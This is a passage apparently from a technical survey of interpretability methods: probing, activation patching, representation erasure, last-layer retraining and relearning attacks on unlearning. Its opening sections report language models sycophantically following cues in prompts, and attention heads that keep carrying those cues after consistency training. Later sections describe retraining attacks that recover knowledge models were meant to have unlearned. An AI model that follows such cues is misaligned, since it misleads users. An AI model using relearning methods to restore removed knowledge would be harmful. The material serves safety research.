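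The researchers call some of these heads readers, because they attend most to the letter of the cued option. Others, called writers, strongly affect the answer but usually attend most to other tokens.

Gupta and colleagues patched seven such heads in Gemma and three in Llama after consistency training. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused, depending on the method and model. In the original models, patching corrected 82% of cue-caused errors in Gemma and 65% in Llama. Patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Most of the remaining errors involved cue types missing from training. On the trained cue alone, patching corrected 72% to 97% of errors, though one of these figures is based on only five errors.

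The pathway therefore persists after consistency training and accounts for most of the remaining errors. But the patching test covers only questions on which training failed, so it does not show what happens to the cue on questions where training worked.

The researchers copied the attention weights from one block of layers in a trained model into the original model and measured how much of the improvement this reproduced. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the cue-carrying heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, while copying the layers after those heads reproduced at most 8%. For BCT on Llama, copying the later layers reproduced a quarter. The test cannot locate RMCT's effect, because RMCT also changes other kinds of weights.

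On the questions that ACT and AttCT fixed in Gemma, the reader heads examined attended about 20% less to the cue, so they kept about four fifths of their attention to it even though the model no longer followed it. Where the model still followed the cue, attention to it fell by 2% or less. This link between attention and behavior is only a correlation, and the amount of attention does not show whether a probe could still read the cued letter from the activations.

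*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) comes closer to measuring decodability. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues took the average difference between a model's activations when it followed a cue and when it resisted one, then used this direction to tell the two cases apart on new datasets. The average AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across five instruction-tuned models. Subtracting the direction from the activations corrected 7% to 20% of the errors caused by cues, so the direction affects the model's answers.

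However, these models had not been consistency-trained, and the probe predicted whether a model would follow the cue, not which letter the cue named. *Many Biases, One Circuit* did not test consistency-trained models either. So neither paper can show that the cue remains decodable after successful consistency training.

The two papers give conflicting accounts of where cue following comes from. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations* found that four of five base models changed their answers less than 4% as often as their instruction-tuned versions, and attributed most of the problem to tuning after pretraining. *Many Biases, One Circuit* found that most base models rarely answer correctly in a chat format, which leaves few correct answers for a cue to change. When prompted in plain text, base models often followed cues. If pretraining already builds the attention heads that carry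 cues, it is less surprising that those heads still work after the small weight changes of consistency training.

A newly trained attacker could settle whether the cue is still decodable. It would have to predict the cued letter from activations at the answer position, using only questions on which the trained model ignores the cue. Activations at the cue's own position would be too easy a target, since the cue is still part of the prompt. The baseline would be the accuracy of a guesser who knows the correct answer and picks among the other options. With four options and a cue that is always wrong, that guesser would name the cued letter a third of the time.

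## Telling removed information from unused information

The attention heads that carry a cue still work after consistency training, even though the model follows the cue less often. This casts doubt on the sixth premise from the first section, that a network does not contain information it does not use. The argument for the premise is that capacity is limited and a unit that encodes a useless feature is unavailable for a useful one, so training should drop useless features even if no loss targets them.

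### Features that the task does not need

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with computer-drawn images that varied in shape, texture and colour. They trained each classifier to recognise one attribute while the other two varied independently of it, then trained linear probes to read all three. Each attribute had seven values in training, so random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

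The probes recovered all three attributes from the untrained network with accuracy well above chance. Training made the attribute needed for the task easier to recover and the other two harder, though the probes still did better than chance on those two. The argument from capacity is partly right, since training suppresses irrelevant features. But a network with random weights already passes on much of the information in its input, and training removes only some of it. To judge what training removed, we need to compare the trained network with an untrained one as well as with chance.

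Features that take several steps to compute behaved differently. In another experiment, each input was a string of 32 bits. The first half contained an easy feature that a linear classifier could read, and the second half contained a hard one that required computing an exclusive-or. The hard feature predicted the label with 90% accuracy throughout. Once the easy feature's accuracy reached 80%, the network relied on it instead. Probes could then barely recover the hard feature, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones.

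A probe could still read individual input bits with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature they belonged to was useless. The hard feature can be lost even so, because errors accumulate when a probe combines bits. If the probe reads each bit correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets the exclusive-or of two bits right 68% of the time, and that of four bits only 56%.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. They then tested how well probes could tell past from present tense in new sentences, where guessing is right 50% of the time. The table gives results for one type of encoder, which started with either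 pretrained or random word vectors.

| Word vectors at the start | Mixed tenses in training | Past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Random | 63.8% | 63.1% |

Whether the task could use tense made almost no difference to how well a probe could read it. Most of the readable information came from the pretrained word vectors. This is good evidence that probing cannot determine what a task requires, but a weak test of the argument from capacity, because tense never varied in the past-tense data and so training did not specifically favor removing it.

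A second experiment by Ravichander and colleagues fits the argument better. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and a random half of the strings also contained an irrelevant "c". Probes detected the "c" well above chance. Shrinking the encoder from 600 units to 10 left accuracy on the main task about the same but made the probes less accurate. So limited capacity does push out irrelevant features, but a large encoder may have enough room to keep them.

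### Removing a property to see whether the model needs it

A network can keep information it does not need, so successfully probing for a property is not evidence that the network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing the property from the representation and measuring how the model's output changes. They applied this to BERT using iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the repeated linear erasure described earlier.

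1. Train a probe to check that the property is readable.
2. Remove the directions that linear classifiers use to predict it.
3. Pass the edited vectors through the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.
4. Repeat with the same number of random directions, to control for the damage that any edit of this size would do.
5. Give the model the true value of the property as an extra input and retrain the layers after the edit. If performance does not recover, the edit also removed something else.

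The table shows results for edits to the last layer. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any edit was 94%. The brackets in the second column give the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

| Property | Probe | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
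| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal. However, the phrase-boundary result applies only when BERT can see the word. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's original training, removal lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% for phrase starts and 56.2% for phrase ends, slightly more than removing random directions did.

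The first row is hard to interpret. INLP removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 coordinates, and the random control did almost as much damage. Restoring the true grammatical relations raised accuracy to only 73.8%, so the edit had destroyed other information too.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these tests with more precise erasure methods. Each cell gives two word-prediction accuracies, the first after removing the property and the second after removing random directions instead.

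| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 types | Part of speech, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

In the rerun, INLP failed the random control for two of the three properties. LEACE passed it for all three, which supports the claim that BERT uses these properties. But the estimated importance of the 12 parts of speech fell to 4 points, from 32 in the original study. Much of the original 32-point drop probably came from damage to other features, although INLP may also have removed nonlinear traces of part of speech that LEACE leaves in place.

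Removing a property may have no effect even if the network uses it. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes for it on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, because those layers had rebuilt much of the property from the information that remained.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching, the method that located the cue-carrying heads, copies activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). If the output moves towards the output for the first input, the copied activations affect the output. When the two inputs differ in only one respect, the effect must come from that difference.

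Patching also avoids some of the damage that erasure does, because the new activations come from a real input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) warns that an edit can break a network's behaviour just by creating activations unlike those the network normally produces. Patching still carries some of this risk, since it may combine activations from two inputs in a way that never occurs naturally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of altered input and measure of success can also change the conclusion.

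Probes and patching disagreed in both directions in the object-counting transformers of *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. The network has a vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector from which it reads its answer. The researchers took an image with two objects, A and B, and made a copy without B. They then copied the vector for object A from the first image into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, even though object A looks the same in both images. Linear probes could recover little about the count from these vectors, so relying on them would have meant missing a place where information about the count affects the answer.

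The summary vector showed the opposite pattern. By the middle layers, probes could read the count from it with over 90% accuracy, but patching the vector changed the answer only when done in the last layers. The researchers suggest that later layers were still writing the count into the vector, which would overwrite the patch. The lack of effect therefore shows that the network did not depend on this copy of the count at that point, though it may still use the count.

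Even if a model uses a property, a probe may read it mostly from features that matter little to the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Only 22 of the 200 features most aligned with the probe were among the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive, compared with about two expected by chance.

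When the researchers removed features that were high on both lists, 13% to 27% of the answers changed, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that were high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap between the first two groups was smaller when the researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other (12.2% against 8.5%). The probe-only features still had far more effect than random ones, so the probe gave some information about what the model uses, though it was a poor guide.

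### Retraining the last layer

A new classifier can still make use of features that the original classifier neglects. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds on land or water backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 98.1% of images correctly on average, but only 74.9% in its worst group, where a group is one combination of bird type and background, such as waterbirds on land.

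The researchers froze the encoder, discarded the last layer, and trained a new one on a small dataset in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 92.9%, and average accuracy fell to 94.2%. The encoder already contained good information about the birds, but the old last layer had given too much weight to the background.

In a more extreme case, no bird in the training images was on the "wrong" background. Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised accuracy in the worst group from 38.4% to 94%. These encoders had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognise birds before training on this dataset.

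Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks scored 0% on images whose halves indicated different labels. A new linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's output still recognised the bottom half well when that half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. When the digit indicated the wrong label in as few as 1% of the training images, the encoder learned all three kinds of bottom half well. The car and truck images resemble Hermann and Lampinen's hard feature, which the network did not have to compute because an easier one was available.

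After retraining, the classifier relies much less on the background, but the frozen encoder contains just as much information about it as before.

### Knowledge stored in the weights

In all of these cases, the information comes from the current input. If an encoder receives an image of a red car, the colour is in the pixels, and the question is whether it reaches a given layer. By contrast, a language model can give the year the World Health Organization was founded even when the prompt does not contain it, because training stored that fact in the model's weights.

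A retraining test for information about the input must keep the encoder frozen. Retraining the whole encoder to recognise colour will probably succeed even if the original representation contained no colour information, because the pixels still contain it. A test for knowledge in the weights can retrain the whole model, but it must not teach the model the facts it is supposed to have forgotten.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed such a test for unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget particular knowledge. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method. Unlearning removes the answer completely if

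I(U(θ); Y) = 0

so that the weights after unlearning would be no different, apart from randomness in training, if the answer had been different. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They split a set of unrelated facts into two groups, T and V, and apply unlearning to both. They then retrain the model on T and test it on V. Learning one fact, such as the date of an event, should not reveal another, so any improvement on V suggests that the weights still contained the facts in V after unlearning.

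The experiments tested three unlearning methods on the eight-billion-parameter model Llama 3, using 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. For knowledge from the model's original training, retraining brought accuracy on the 157 test facts back to at least 88% of the accuracy of a model that had never undergone unlearning, so the methods had mostly made the facts harder to access rather than removing them.

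Made-up birthdays, which the researchers had added to the model by fine-tuning, were an exception. For two of the methods, accuracy recovered to less than 35% of the original. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing gets some right. A model never trained on the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly all the birthday information. Tests that use recently added facts can therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is for older knowledge.

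Failing to recover V does not prove that it was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that a model could hide each fact in a different part of the network, in which case recovering one would not help recover the others. They partly tested this by training only the first half of a model's layers to teach it birthdays, then training only the second half to suppress some of those birthdays, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays was 35% and returned to 83% after retraining, so retraining was able to recover hidden facts in this case.

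Retraining restores less accuracy after newer unlearning methods. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested this on dates of twentieth-century events, for which Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 68.4%. A standard unlearning method lowered accuracy to 33.0%, and retraining raised it to 64.3%. With two modifications to the method, accuracy was 31.7% after unlearning and only 33.7% after retraining. However, the modified method also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 65.1% to 57.2%.

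Xiao and colleagues found that standard unlearning mostly changes activations along the directions in which they vary most. Many facts share these directions, so retraining on some facts reverses the change for others. In their simplified theory, the share of a change that retraining reverses after T steps is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction and c is a constant. If cσ² is 0.1, then 50 steps reverse 99% of the change. With a hundredth of the variance, 50 steps reverse 5%, but 5,000 steps would again reverse 99%. On this formula alone, a method that resists a short attack might only have made recovery slower. Xiao and colleagues add that the retraining signal along low-variance directions tends to average out, which would limit even a long attack.

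*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) also varied the length of the attack, which retrained an unlearned model on two of five topics. The model then correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Recovery was small but had not clearly stopped. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forgotten data. If the same retraining helps only the unlearned model, that model must have kept some information from that data.

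### What each test can support

In the table, a network passes a test if the test finds no sign of the target signal.

| Test | What a pass supports | What a fail supports |
|---|---|---|
| Change the signal in the input and compare outputs | The output does not depend on the signal for the inputs tested. The representation may still contain it. | The signal affects the output. |
| Linear probe on the frozen encoder | Linear predictors cannot read the signal at this layer. | The signal is readable, directly or through correlated content. The network may not use it. |
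| Newly trained nonlinear attacker | Attackers of this kind, with this much data, cannot read it. | The layer contains information about the signal, even if a linear probe missed it. |
| Intervention on the representation | The output does not need the part that was edited. Another copy may still matter. | The edited part affects the output. Controls must show that the signal is the reason. |
| Retraining: a new head on the frozen encoder | This head could not use the signal for the new task. | Later users of the encoder can exploit the signal. |
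| Retraining: some forgotten facts, tested on others | This attack did not recover the knowledge. | The weights still contained it, if a model that never had it does not improve as much. |

Suppose an encoder turns each image into three numbers, (s, b, q), and a head uses only s to tell cars from vans. The target signal is colour. As in the first section, b is direction and k is colour, each coded as +1 or −1. For 90% of images q equals b·k, and for the other 10% it equals −b·k. Colour, direction and vehicle type are independent, and both values of each are equally common.

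Repainting the vehicles does not change the head's outputs, so the network passes the first test. It also passes the second, because a linear probe cannot multiply b by q. But a nonlinear attacker that computes this product predicts the right colour 90% of the time.

Swapping q between red and blue vehicles changes no answers either, which confirms that this head does not use q. Erasing colour with LEACE would not have tested this, because LEACE would leave these vectors unchanged.

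Now suppose that someone reuses the encoder for a task whose label matches the colour in 90% of images and is otherwise unrelated to the three numbers. A new nonlinear head that estimates the colour from b·q is right with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

compared with 50% for guessing. If the designer deletes q before sharing the encoder, both this head and the attacker fall to 50%, while the original head's answers stay the same. Retraining the whole encoder for the new task could still bring colour back from the pixels.
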